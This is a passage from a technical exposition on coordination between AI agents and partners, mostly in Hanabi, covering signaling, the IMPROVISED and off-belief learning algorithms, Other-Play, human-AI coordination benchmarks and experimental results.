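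Suppose Ann jumps anyway. With a tiger below, jumping scores −10 or −20, so it is never better than staying. With a trampoline, it scores 1 if Ben pulls the lever. If Ben assumes Ann is acting rationally, he can infer that there is a trampoline, so he pulls the lever. Ann can predict this, so she jumps whenever she sees a trampoline and stays otherwise. The average score is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$, the best the team can achieve. The blueprint also fails the intuitive criterion, since Ann could benefit from jumping only if there is a trampoline.

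Ben reaches the opposite conclusion if he treats the jump as a mistake. Under the blueprint he would leave the lever alone, so Ann loses 10 points by jumping whichever device is there. The jump is therefore equally likely in both cases, even under the softmax model, in which mistakes that lose more points are rarer. Ben still gives the trampoline a 10% chance. Pulling the lever would then average $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-20) = -17.9$, so he accepts the loss of 10 and leaves the lever alone.

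Learning programs rarely find the solution. MAPPO, a standard method for training teams, succeeded in 2 of the 20 runs by Hu and colleagues. Another method, QMIX, failed with all 24 combinations of settings they tried. The programs quickly learned to avoid the large penalties and then stopped jumping and pulling the lever.

### The finesse, turn by turn

Hanabi players have long used the same kind of reasoning in the finesse. In an example from Bard and colleagues, Ann moves first, then Ben, then a third player, here called Carol. The white stack needs a 2 and the red stack is empty. Carol holds a red 2, and Ben holds a red 1 but doesn't know it.

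1. Ann tells Carol that she has a 2. Carol assumes that Ann is pointing out a playable card, so she takes it for the white 2.
2. Ben can see that it is the red 2, and that Carol is about to lose a life by playing it. Ann can see this too, so why would she give such a hint? It makes sense if Ben holds the red 1 and can play it before Carol's turn. He plays his newest card, about which he has had no hint, and it is the red 1.
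3. Carol plays her 2. She may still think it is white, but it now fits on the red stack.

The team has played two cards using one hint token. Ben also has to know which of his cards to play, so the finesse works only if the red 1 is where both players would expect it, usually in the newest card's position. Carol doesn't have to notice anything unusual, because the ordinary reading of the hint leads her to the right move once Ben has played.

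### How IMPROVISED finds a deviation

To find such moves, a program has to change two players' actions together, and there are far too many combinations to list. Hu and colleagues developed an algorithm called IMPROVISED that limits the search:

1. The program draws possible private states for Ann from the public belief. In the finesse, she and Ben both see Carol's cards, so their common belief can include those, and what Ben doesn't know is what Ann sees in his hand.
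2. It keeps only those actions of Ann's that the blueprint would not take in any of the sampled states.
3. For each remaining action $u_1$ and each response $u_2$, it simulates the rest of the game and computes
$$\bar q(u_1,u_2) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\, \max\big[q_\pi(B,x,u_1,u_2),\; q_\pi(B,x)\big]$$
4. For each $u_1$, it turns these averages into probabilities for Ben's responses with the softmax formula. This gives the response function $f$.
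5. Ann now uses what she really sees. If some deviation, followed by the response that $f$ predicts, beats the blueprint by more than a set margin, she makes it. Otherwise she follows the blueprint.
6. If Ben sees an action that the blueprint rules out, he computes $f$ from the same public belief and responds accordingly.

Step 3 takes the maximum because Ann deviates only when she can see that it will help. In the trampoline-tiger game, jumping and pulling the lever scores $0.1 \times \max(1,0) + 0.9 \times \max(-20,0) = 0.1$. With a plain average, the pair would score −17.9 and the program would reject it.

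The softmax formula deals with ties. Suppose a hint could mean that Ben should play either his newest card or his oldest, and both responses have the same average value. Ben can't know which one Ann has in mind. With $f$, Ann assumes he will choose each half the time, and she gives the hint only if it is worth that risk.

Hu and colleagues tested two versions. IMPROVISED-E ranks Ben's responses by their average value, as above. IMPROVISED-P ranks them by how often the pair of actions would beat the blueprint, regardless of the size of the gain. IMPROVISED-E would rank a pair with a 10% chance of gaining 5 points above one with a 40% chance of gaining 1 point, while IMPROVISED-P would reverse that order. Hu and colleagues thought IMPROVISED-P might be closer to how people reason.

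### Results in three-player Hanabi

A finesse is useful only if Carol then plays the right card. To find a suitable blueprint, Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 games with each of four programs and looked for positions where a finesse was possible. They forced the first two players to carry it out and checked whether the third completed it:

| Blueprint | Positions where a finesse was possible | Third player completed it |
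|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 1,375 | 43% |
| Other-play | 1,537 | 33% |
| Off-belief learning | 1,100 | 32% |
| Network imitating human players | 1,376 | 86% |

The first three programs learned without human games, and they never made a finesse of their own accord. The imitation network did so once in the 1,183 positions where the third player would have completed it. Hu and colleagues chose it as the blueprint and counted how many finesses each search method made in a random selection of those positions. A preprint used 200 positions and the published paper used 1,000:

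| Method | Finesses in 200 positions | Finesses in 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 | 0 |
| SPARTA | 15 | 52 |
| IMPROVISED-E | 51 | 264 |
| IMPROVISED-P | 62 | 269 |

In the preprint, Hu and colleagues took IMPROVISED-P's advantage as support for their idea about human reasoning, but the difference almost disappeared in the larger test. Both versions made a finesse in only about a quarter of the positions. In the rest, the algorithm either found no worthwhile deviation or chose a different kind.

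Using IMPROVISED only in those 1,000 positions raised the average score from 17.18 to 18.08 with the E version and to 18.18 with the P version. When IMPROVISED-E could act at any point in the game, the average over 100 games rose from 17.80 to 23.54.

Finesses account for little of this larger gain. IMPROVISED-E made 29 of them in the 100 games, compared with three by SPARTA. Each finesse gets two cards played, so the 29 contributed roughly half a point per game. The standard errors imply that individual scores varied by about 8.5 points under the blueprint but by only 1.4 with IMPROVISED-E. The blueprint probably lost some games outright, for a score of 0, and much of the rest of the gain seems to come from the search preventing these losses. SPARTA might have prevented many of them too, so its score in the same games would be the right comparison.

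Working out the deviation and the response took about two hours for a single position, and a full game took 10 to 12 hours on 20 processor cores and two graphics processors. To save time in the full games, the two players shared one copy of $f$ instead of each computing their own. Hu and colleagues found that the results varied little between runs, but these games did not test whether the players would always agree if they computed $f$ independently.

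The algorithm also requires each player to know the teammates' policies exactly and to assume that the teammates use IMPROVISED too. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition is realistic with unfamiliar partners.

A team that trains together can do well without such deviations. The mirror-descent search of Sokota and colleagues can't choose an action that has probability zero in the blueprint, because that probability stays at zero however good the action looks. Yet Ataraxos, which uses this search, comes close to the maximum score with three players. IMPROVISED is more relevant to a team that already has conventions, such as those of human players, and wants to go beyond them without a new agreement.

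### Telling a signal from a mistake

Ben doesn't have to choose between the two explanations. He can give each a probability and let Bayes' rule weigh them. In the trampoline-tiger game, suppose Ann always jumps if there is a trampoline, and jumps by mistake with probability $\epsilon$ if there is a tiger. After she jumps, the chance of a trampoline is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,\epsilon}$$

| Chance of jumping by mistake | Chance of a trampoline | Average if Ben pulls | Average if he doesn't |
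|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | −0.7 | −10 |
| 10% | 53% | −8.9 | −10 |
| 20% | 36% | −12.5 | −10 |

Ben should pull the lever as long as he puts the chance of a mistake below about 12%. If he thinks Ann would see the opportunity only half the time when there is a trampoline, the limit falls to about 6%, because a clever move is more likely to be an accident when the partner rarely looks for one.

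Ann needs to be much more confident to jump than Ben does to pull the lever. Once she has jumped, they lose 10 points unless he pulls it, so he should pull even if the chance of a trampoline is slightly under half. Before she jumps, though, Ann can still get 0 by staying on the balcony. If Ben pulls with probability $r$, jumping onto a trampoline averages $r - 10(1-r)$, which is positive only if $r$ is above about 91%. Ann should therefore stay unless she is nearly sure that Ben will understand her, even if he would in fact have understood.

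*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* proves a similar result for the finesse. Player b can interpret the hint only if she knows player a's strategy. If she does, the finesse would work, but a can't rely on it without knowing that b knows the strategy. In this model the finesse is already part of a's strategy, so the hint doesn't surprise b and she can use the ordinary filter. Players who adopt the finesse as a convention no longer need to guess whether an odd hint was deliberate, as long as they all remember it.

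Without a convention, Ben can check whether Ann could have made the move deliberately. She must have been able to see the fact that would justify it. In the finesse, she can see Ben's red 1, but she couldn't be signaling the identity of a card still in the deck. Ben must also be able to work out the intended response from what they both know. If several cards in his hand could equally well be the one she means, a careful partner would probably have chosen another hint, so her move is more likely to be a mistake.

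A player who looks for hidden signals may also see them in ordinary hints. Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, therefore gave language models one position with a finesse in progress and one without, which they call an anti-finesse. In the finesse position, the model had received the hint and needed to wait for its partner to play first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, waited in about 20% of trials when it had only a written description, and in every trial when it had to pick from three actions that a planning program had ranked.

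A model that always waited would get a perfect score in the finesse position, so a perfect score there doesn't by itself show that a model recognized the signal. To show that, the model would also have to act on the hint in the anti-finesse position. The researchers used a single situation for each position and repeated it many times, and "wait" isn't a legal move in real Hanabi.

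## Partners whose conventions are unknown or misjudged

Ben can also misread a move that doesn't surprise him. If he is wrong about Ann's habits, her hint may fit his model of her and still lead him to the wrong belief.

### Confident errors from a wrong model

Suppose one of Ben's cards is equally likely to be playable or not. On each turn, Ann gives a certain signal with probability 0.9 if the card is playable and 0.2 if it isn't, whatever she did on earlier turns. Ben has the two numbers reversed. The card is playable, and Ann gives the signal three times. Ben calculates that the odds against the card being playable are

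$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^3 \approx 91$$

to 1, so he is about 99% sure of the wrong state. With the right numbers, the same signals would have made him 99% sure of the right one. After one signal he was only 82% sure, so more evidence has made his error worse.

Ann's behavior gives him no warning, because she signals 90% of the time, exactly as he expects if the card isn't playable. He will discover the mistake only when he sees the card.

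In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where beliefs settle when the observer's model is wrong. Suppose the hidden state stays the same while the partner acts many times, each time independently. Let $p(u)$ be how often the partner really takes action $u$, and $m(u \mid x)$ how often the observer's model predicts it in state $x$. The belief settles on the state with the smallest value of

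$$D(x) = \sum_u p(u) \log \frac{p(u)}{m(u \mid x)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the predictions match the real behavior and increases as they differ more. In the example, it is 0 for "not playable" and 1.15 for "playable", so Ben's belief settles on "not playable", which is the wrong state.

A less drastic mistake can have the same effect. Suppose Ben correctly believes that most partners signal 90% of the time when the card is playable and 20% when it isn't, but Ann signals only 50% of the time when it is. The divergence is 0.51 for "playable" and 0.22 for "not playable", so Ben again becomes sure of the wrong state. He would settle on the right one only if Ann signaled more than 58% of the time. This time he could notice that something is wrong, since a rate of 50% fits neither prediction. But Bayes' rule only compares the two states, so applying it wouldn't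 show him that both fit badly.

### Prediction and inference

It might seem that Ben should simply use whichever model best predicts Ann's moves. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the better predictor can be worse at inferring the hidden state. In their example, there are two states, three possible actions and nine recorded moves:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
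|---|---|---|---|
| Times taken in state 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times taken in state 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model predicts exactly these proportions in each state. The other predicts them correctly in state 1 but swaps the probabilities of actions 2 and 3 in state 2. The recorded moves are four times as likely under the first model as under the second.

Only action 2 leaves any doubt about the state. If the observer starts from even odds, the accurate model assigns each state a probability of 1/2 after action 2, while the inaccurate model assigns 2/3 to state 2. State 2 was the true state in two of the three cases, so the inaccurate model assigns the true states a higher combined probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125.

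The result in this example depends on the prior. State 2 accounts for six of the nine moves, but the observer treats the states as equally likely, and the second model's mistake happens to correct for that. With a prior of 2/3 for state 2, the accurate model is better at both prediction and inference. Of two imperfect models, one can still be better at prediction and the other at inference, because a model affects the inference only through its likelihood ratios between states.

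### Assuming that a person is teaching

A robot can learn a goal from a person's actions, as in the table-laying example. A person who is teaching chooses actions partly to inform the robot, while a person who isn't teaching just pursues the goal. Milli and Dragan asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching.

Suppose a robot watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone who isn't teaching is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement. The robot starts from even odds and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes that the person isn't teaching, it assigns a probability of 1/3 to the grass being allowed. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it rules this out. Wrongly assuming that someone is teaching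 therefore makes the robot too confident, while the opposite mistake makes it too cautious.

Let $H_0$ be a person who isn't teaching and $H_1$ one who is, and let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be robots that respond as well as possible to each. If $u_{ij}$ is the payoff that person $H_i$ and robot $R_j$ share, then

$$u_{11} \ge u_{10} \ge u_{00} \ge u_{01}$$

The left and right inequalities hold because each robot is the best partner for the person it expects. The middle one holds because teaching, by definition, does at least as well with $R_0$ as not teaching. So the worst combination is a robot that expects teaching and a person who doesn't teach. The ranking doesn't determine which robot to build, because $R_1$ may do better on average if most people teach.

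Milli and Dragan tested how a robot does when it misjudges whether a person is teaching, using data from 60 people who had moved through grids toward a goal. Tiles of three colors were either safe or cost points, and the robot had to infer which colors were safe. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. As the theory predicts, a robot that wrongly assumed people were teaching did worse than one that wrongly assumed they weren't. But even when people were teaching, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the other, though this difference was not statistically significant.

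One reason may be that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The teaching model fit only 70% of participants better than the ordinary model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. But at 90% the first robot would still have been more accurate than the other, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a mixed model that predicted people much better did not improve its inferences.

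### Cross-play failures and Other-Play

Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) misinterpret each other's signals and act on the wrong meanings. Twelve agents, from three training runs for each of four network designs, averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. If they had only failed to understand each other's signals, they could still have used the grounded information.

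How badly SAD agents do together varies widely. In a later test, 13 of them averaged 6.26, while one published agent averaged 20.99 with partners that differed only in their random seed.

Hu and colleagues developed Other-Play to reduce these failures. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the 1-point levers, but nothing distinguishes these nine, so strangers who each pick one will match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The strangers should both choose the 0.9-point lever instead.

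Other-Play finds this answer by training an agent with partners whose policies have randomly relabeled states and actions:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of relabelings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colors (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). In each training game, the program shuffles the colors separately for each player, so what Ann calls red may be blue to Ben, and a convention that gives red a special meaning stops working.

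Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, with and without an extra task in which the network also learned to predict whether cards were playable or safe to discard:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task wasn't designed for unfamiliar partners, but it helped even more than Other-Play. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to rely on grounded information and confident predictions.

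Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These scores count the cards on the stacks even when the team lost all its lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. Under the published rules, those games would have scored 0.

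Other-Play leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. One agent trained with it used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are shuffled. The method also requires knowing the game's symmetries, which can be hard to find. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns a broader set of transformations than relabelings. In Hanabi, agents trained with 11 of these transformations averaged 23.59 points when playing with transformed copies of themselves, though this is not a cross-play score.

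Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoid the need for symmetries. They start with a random policy and train each level to play well with the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this approach without success, but Cui and colleagues made it work by training all the levels at the same time.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning (OBL) removes all inferences from the partner's choices and then adds them back one level at a time. An OBL agent interprets every past action as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen it, but expects everyone to follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. Hu and colleagues define the value of a player's history $\tau^i$ as

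$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$$

The belief about what has happened comes from $\pi_0$, and the expected score from that point on comes from $\pi_1$. The value $Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}$ of each action follows in the same way, and the new policy is

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) \propto \exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)/T\big)$$

This is the softmax formula again, with $1/T$ in place of $\beta$.

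At the first level, $\pi_0$ chooses actions at random, so Ben learns only the grounded information from past actions. Any $\pi_0$ that ignores private information has the same effect. Ben knows that Ann doesn't play at random, but this false assumption is much safer than reversed numbers. He misses some of what he could have learned from her choices, but the assumption can't make him confident in a meaning that she didn't intend.

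Ann still has a reason to give useful hints, because she expects Ben to make good use of the facts. But she knows he won't consider why she chose a particular hint, so she has to tell him enough facts to justify his move on their own.

At the second level, Ben interprets Ann's actions as if she had followed the first-level policy. A first-level player tends to point out facts that will help, so Ben treats a hint about a card as evidence that the card is useful. If Ann passes over a move that looks good, he infers that she probably knows a reason not to make it. At the third level, players assume that their partners made these inferences when choosing their past actions, and so on.

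### The pet-guessing game

Hu and colleagues use a small game to show how OBL differs from other methods. A hidden pet is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Ann can see which it is, but Ben can't. Ann can turn on a light, leave it off, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Ben can see the pet. If she doesn't end the game, Ben can guess the pet or end the game for half a point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

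At the first level of OBL, Ben treats the light as random, so he still gives each pet a 50% chance. A guess would average 0, and he does better to stop. Ann can therefore work out what each action is worth:

| Ann's action | Ben's response | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the light on or leaves it off | Stops | 0.5 |
| Ends the game | None | 1 |
| Removes the barrier | Sees the pet and guesses correctly | 10 − 5 = 5 |

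She removes the barrier. If the two had agreed on a code for the light, using the light would have been better, because they would have scored 10. Agents trained by self-play invent such a code, but "on" means dog in about half the runs and cat in the rest. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from different runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the others scored −10, for an average of about 0.

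Learning to play well with a random partner doesn't solve the problem either. If Ben chose at random between "cat", "dog" and stopping, he would average only 0.17 points even after seeing the pet. Removing the barrier would then be worth −4.83 points, so Ann would end the game for 1 point instead. OBL avoids this because it treats only past actions as random. Ann still expects Ben to use what he sees, so she can give up points to show him the pet.

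In theory, the second level of OBL makes the same choice. First-level players gain nothing by using the light differently for cats and dogs, so the light still carries no information. In practice, separate runs began to differ at higher levels. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that occur rarely in training, where small errors grow from one level to the next.

### Why separate runs reach the same policy

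Hu and colleagues prove that for a given $\pi_0$ and any $T$ above 0, only one $\pi_1$ is possible. The proof works backward from the end of the game. On the final turn, $\pi_0$ determines the player's belief about the hidden cards, and no moves follow, so each action has a fixed value. The softmax formula turns these values into fixed probabilities and gives equally good actions the same probability. On the turn before, $\pi_0$ again determines the belief, and the policy for the final turn is already known, so the action probabilities are fixed there too. The same argument applies to every earlier turn.

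This doesn't work for self-play, because the belief on the final turn depends on how the players chose their earlier moves, and those choices depended on what they expected to happen on the final turn. Several combinations of earlier and final-turn play can be consistent, and different runs may find different ones.

The proof requires players to take turns. Suppose two players choose 1 or 2 at the same time and score a point if they match. There are no past actions to interpret, so OBL is the same as self-play and may settle on either number. Hu and colleagues suggest putting such moves in order and hiding the first from the second player, who assumes that $\pi_0$ chose it. This makes the policy unique but not necessarily good. With a random $\pi_0$, the second player has no reason to prefer either number, so the first has none either, and they average half a point. The order chosen can also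 change the resulting policy.

A second theorem guarantees that a new level is at most slightly worse than the one before:

$$J(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_0) - \frac{t_{\max} T}{e}$$

Here $t_{\max}$ is the maximum number of turns. The possible loss disappears as $T$ approaches 0. Since exact calculations always give the same policies, the guarantee applies to cross-play as well as self-play.

Hanabi is too large for exact calculations, so Hu and colleagues use neural networks:

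1. They train a belief network to predict a player's hand from games played with $\pi_0$.
2. On each turn of a training game, the program draws a hand from this network and puts it into a copy of the game.
3. It applies the player's action in the copy, lets the partner respond with the current $\pi_1$, and uses the result to estimate the action's value.
4. When training is complete, $\pi_1$ becomes the $\pi_0$ of the next level.

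Giving an ordinary learning agent the grounded belief as an input wouldn't be enough, because its partners could still develop a code and the agent could learn to read their actions directly.

### OBL results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained each level five times and tested the agents with each other and with three unfamiliar partners. One of these partners had learned to signal mostly by rank and another mostly by color. The third, Clone Bot, imitates human players' moves.

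| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank partner | With color partner | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
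| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents used different network designs from the rest, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Other-Play's high score with the rank partner is misleading because that partner was one of the Other-Play agents.

OBL scored almost as well in cross-play as in self-play, as the uniqueness theorem predicts. Most of the improvement with Clone Bot came at level 2, and the gain from level 3 to level 4 was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. With the rank partner, the score fell after level 2, so deeper reasoning doesn't help with every partner. The extra inferences are useful only if the partner's choices resemble those of the level below.

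At level 1, players knew both the color and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. At higher levels, they played more cards that they knew only in part.

In three-player games, OBL level 4 averaged 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play. With Clone Bot, OBL scored highest at level 2, with 14.09, compared with 12.18 for Other-Play.

OBL agents still score well below what is possible with human-like partners. They get only about 16 points because they never learn which conventions their partner uses. In a later experiment, an agent trained specifically to play with a similar imitation network averaged 23.19 with it.

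### Learning from many partners

Ben can allow for unknown conventions by treating them as another hidden fact. If $m$ is one possible set of habits, he updates his belief about the habits and the cards together:

$$P(x, m \mid u) \propto P(x)\,P(m)\,P(u \mid x, m)$$

Suppose Ann's partner isn't sure whether she signals playable cards 90% of the time and others 20%, or the reverse, and gives each convention a 50% chance. He learns nothing about the card from her first signal, because its probability is 55% whether or not the card is playable. But if he then sees that the card was playable, the chance that she uses the first convention rises to $0.9/(0.9+0.2)$, or 82%. When she signals another card that he thought had a 50% chance of being playable, he can raise that chance to 70%.

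In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) trained networks to infer private information from a partner's actions without listing the conventions the partner might follow. Each network learned to predict hidden cards by training on games played by 6 or 12 different policies. It then predicted the cards in games played by a policy it had never seen, almost as accurately as a network trained on that policy.

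They also trained agents to play well with six policies, with and without the belief network's internal state as an extra input, and tested them with policies they hadn't met:

| Agent | With unseen SAD partners | With unseen Other-Play partners |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with six policies | 10.29 | 17.49 |
| Same, with the belief network | 12.36 | 18.30 |
| Same, with the belief network and search | 12.47 | 18.41 |

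For comparison, the SAD agents in this study averaged 6.26 with each other, and the Other-Play agents averaged 16.88. With SAD partners, training with several policies probably improved scores more than the belief network did, which added about two points. With Other-Play partners, the belief network's effect was small and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. A belief network trained only on SAD games also slightly raised the average with Other-Play partners, from 17.49 to 18.11.

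These scores are much lower than OBL's cross-play scores, but the task is harder. In cross-play, an OBL agent only has to cooperate with agents trained by the same method. Muglich and colleagues' agents played with partners trained by a different method, and the SAD partners had not been trained to play with strangers.

### Staying close to human play

If the partner is a person, records of human games can show which conventions to expect. A simple method is to train a network to imitate people and then train an agent to play as well as possible with it. But the agent may find strange moves that happen to work with the network but would confuse a real person. Hu and colleagues therefore made their agent favor moves that people would make.

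They first trained an imitation network on about 235,000 games from the website BoardGameArena. To model stronger players too, they generated new games with the same kind of update as mirror-descent search, using the imitation network as the blueprint and $1/\lambda$ as the step size. A large $\lambda$ keeps the search close to human play, and a smaller one makes it stronger. The imitation network averaged 19.72 points in self-play. A second network, trained on the new games, averaged 21.81 to 22.66, depending on $\lambda$.

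Next, they trained the agent to play with this second network and to choose the action with the highest value of $Q(a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{human}}(a)$, where $\pi_{\text{human}}(a)$ is the original imitation network's probability for the action. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 here. If people would choose one move 50% of the time and another 1%, the agent picks the rarer one only if it is worth at least 0.39 points more. During real games, the agent also searches ahead to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

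In the first experiment, 56 people of varied skill each played one game with a human expert, one with this agent and one with an agent trained by the simpler method. They didn't know who their partners were. The total includes two newcomers, whom the table doesn't list separately:

| People tested | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With the human-like agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
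| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Experts did very well with other experts, who mostly know the same few sets of conventions, but poorly with beginners. They may have expected beginners to understand hints that only make sense within those conventions. The agents had learned from a wider range of players. Each average has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that the agents were better partners overall than the experts, or show which of the two agents was better.

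In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents. They averaged 22.23 points with the human-like agent and had perfect scores in 32% of games, compared with 21.21 points and 23% with the simpler agent. These differences were also not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

### Adapting during play

An agent that trains with many different partners can learn to work out each one's strategy as it plays. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each agent trained in games of 100 rounds, half of them against other learning agents and half against simple programs. Each program had randomly set probabilities of cooperating after each possible result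 of the previous round.

The agents did not know whom they were playing, so they had to infer it from the moves. An agent trained only against the simple programs learned to identify its opponent's strategy and respond well within a single game. Agents trained against the full mixture of opponents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the simple programs, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to betray each other.

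Weis and colleagues found that an adaptable player is open to extortion, and they explain the cooperation as the outcome of both players trying to extort each other. This part of the result doesn't carry over to games with a shared reward, such as Hanabi, where Ann has no reason to exploit Ben. But the way the agents learned to recognize strategies doesn't depend on conflict, and varied partners could train the same skill in a cooperative game. The main obstacle in Hanabi is that games are short. Two-player games between people last about 65 turns, and each situation that would reveal a particular convention may come up only once or twice.

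### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Researchers used to test their agents with different imitation networks, often unpublished, which made the results hard to compare. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues set up a challenge that gives everyone the same partners. To make these partners, they trained imitation networks on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for moving away from human play.

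The improvement mattered because the original networks lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of two-player self-play games, compared with at most 0.1% for the final versions. The final versions predicted people's moves slightly less accurately, but were still right 63% of the time.

Researchers can access these partners only online, for one registered test of 1,000 games. They can train on 3,079 of the human games, of which 1,858 are for two players. These were the first two-player results:

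| Agent | Uses the human games | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 4 | No | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained to play with an imitation network | Yes | 19.41 | 20 |
| Trained with a population of self-play agents | No | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation improved by self-play | Yes | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | No | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation alone | Yes | 2.12 | 0 |

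OBL came first without seeing any human games. The second-place agent could have done much better with more data. A version trained with an imitation of the full collection of human games averaged 22.59, about what the human-like partners scored with each other.

The challenge also asks agents to predict people's moves in games they haven't seen. Imitation alone predicted these moves better than OBL, although OBL scored ten times as many points as imitation with the human-like partners. An agent can predict typical moves accurately and still play badly once its own mistakes lead to positions that people rarely reach.

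DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 5.43 points in two-player games, and 9.91 when the prompt described the human conventions. With the conventions in the prompt, it averaged 14.62 in three-player games. This was the highest three-player score, but the researchers had no three-player version of OBL to test. The model played only 100 games.

The human-like partners are a substitute for people, and Dizdarević and colleagues say the next step is to test them in games with real players. They also learned only from games that follow one family of conventions, which players combine in different ways, so a high score with them doesn't show that an agent would do equally well with beginners on another website.

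The challenge covers only standard Hanabi with two or three players. Most learning agents can play only in teams of the size they trained with. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes the game to the agent in text so that one agent can play in teams of any size.

### Partners who are sometimes out of sight

In Hanabi, Ben always sees what Ann does, but a robot in a kitchen may lose sight of its partner and then have no action to interpret. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for this situation that maintains separate beliefs about where its partner is and what the partner is likely to do.

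The training target for the location belief combines the partner's true position with all the places they could have reached since the agent last saw them. The longer the partner is out of sight, the more places the target includes, until eventually every place is equally likely. This keeps the agent from learning to be more certain than its observations allow. The agent also learns to predict the partner's next few actions and longer-term tendencies. Training uses the partner's real positions and actions, but the agent has to act on its own observations alone.

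Yang and colleagues also changed how they generate training partners. Two partners with different habits can look the same to an agent that sees only part of what they do. A first network therefore learns to tell them apart from both players' views combined, and a second learns to match it using only one player's view. They tested the complete method with 12 partners that hadn't appeared in training:

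| Layout | New method | Best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 | 165.5 |
| Hallway | 78.1 | 61.5 |
| FC | 25.4 | 24.0 |
| Ring | 125.8 | 77.3 |

The new method was clearly better in three of the four layouts, but in FC the difference was much smaller than the uncertainty. The method combines better beliefs with more varied training partners, so these scores don't show how much of the gain came from the beliefs.

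## How well people and language models draw these inferences

When Ann gives Ben a hint, he has to consider what she would have done if his cards had been different. An ordinary game is a poor test of how well people do this, because a player who misreads a hint may have reasoned correctly but misjudged the partner's habits. Economists have therefore run experiments in which people know exactly how the other players choose.

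### Voting alongside two computers

In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) asked people to vote on the color of a ball they could not see. A program drew the ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls, and the person knew how many there were of each color. The person and two computers then voted, and the person won two dollars if the majority chose the correct color. The computers voted according to the ball's actual color, using a rule the person knew. If the ball was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each independently voted blue with a certain probability and otherwise voted red.

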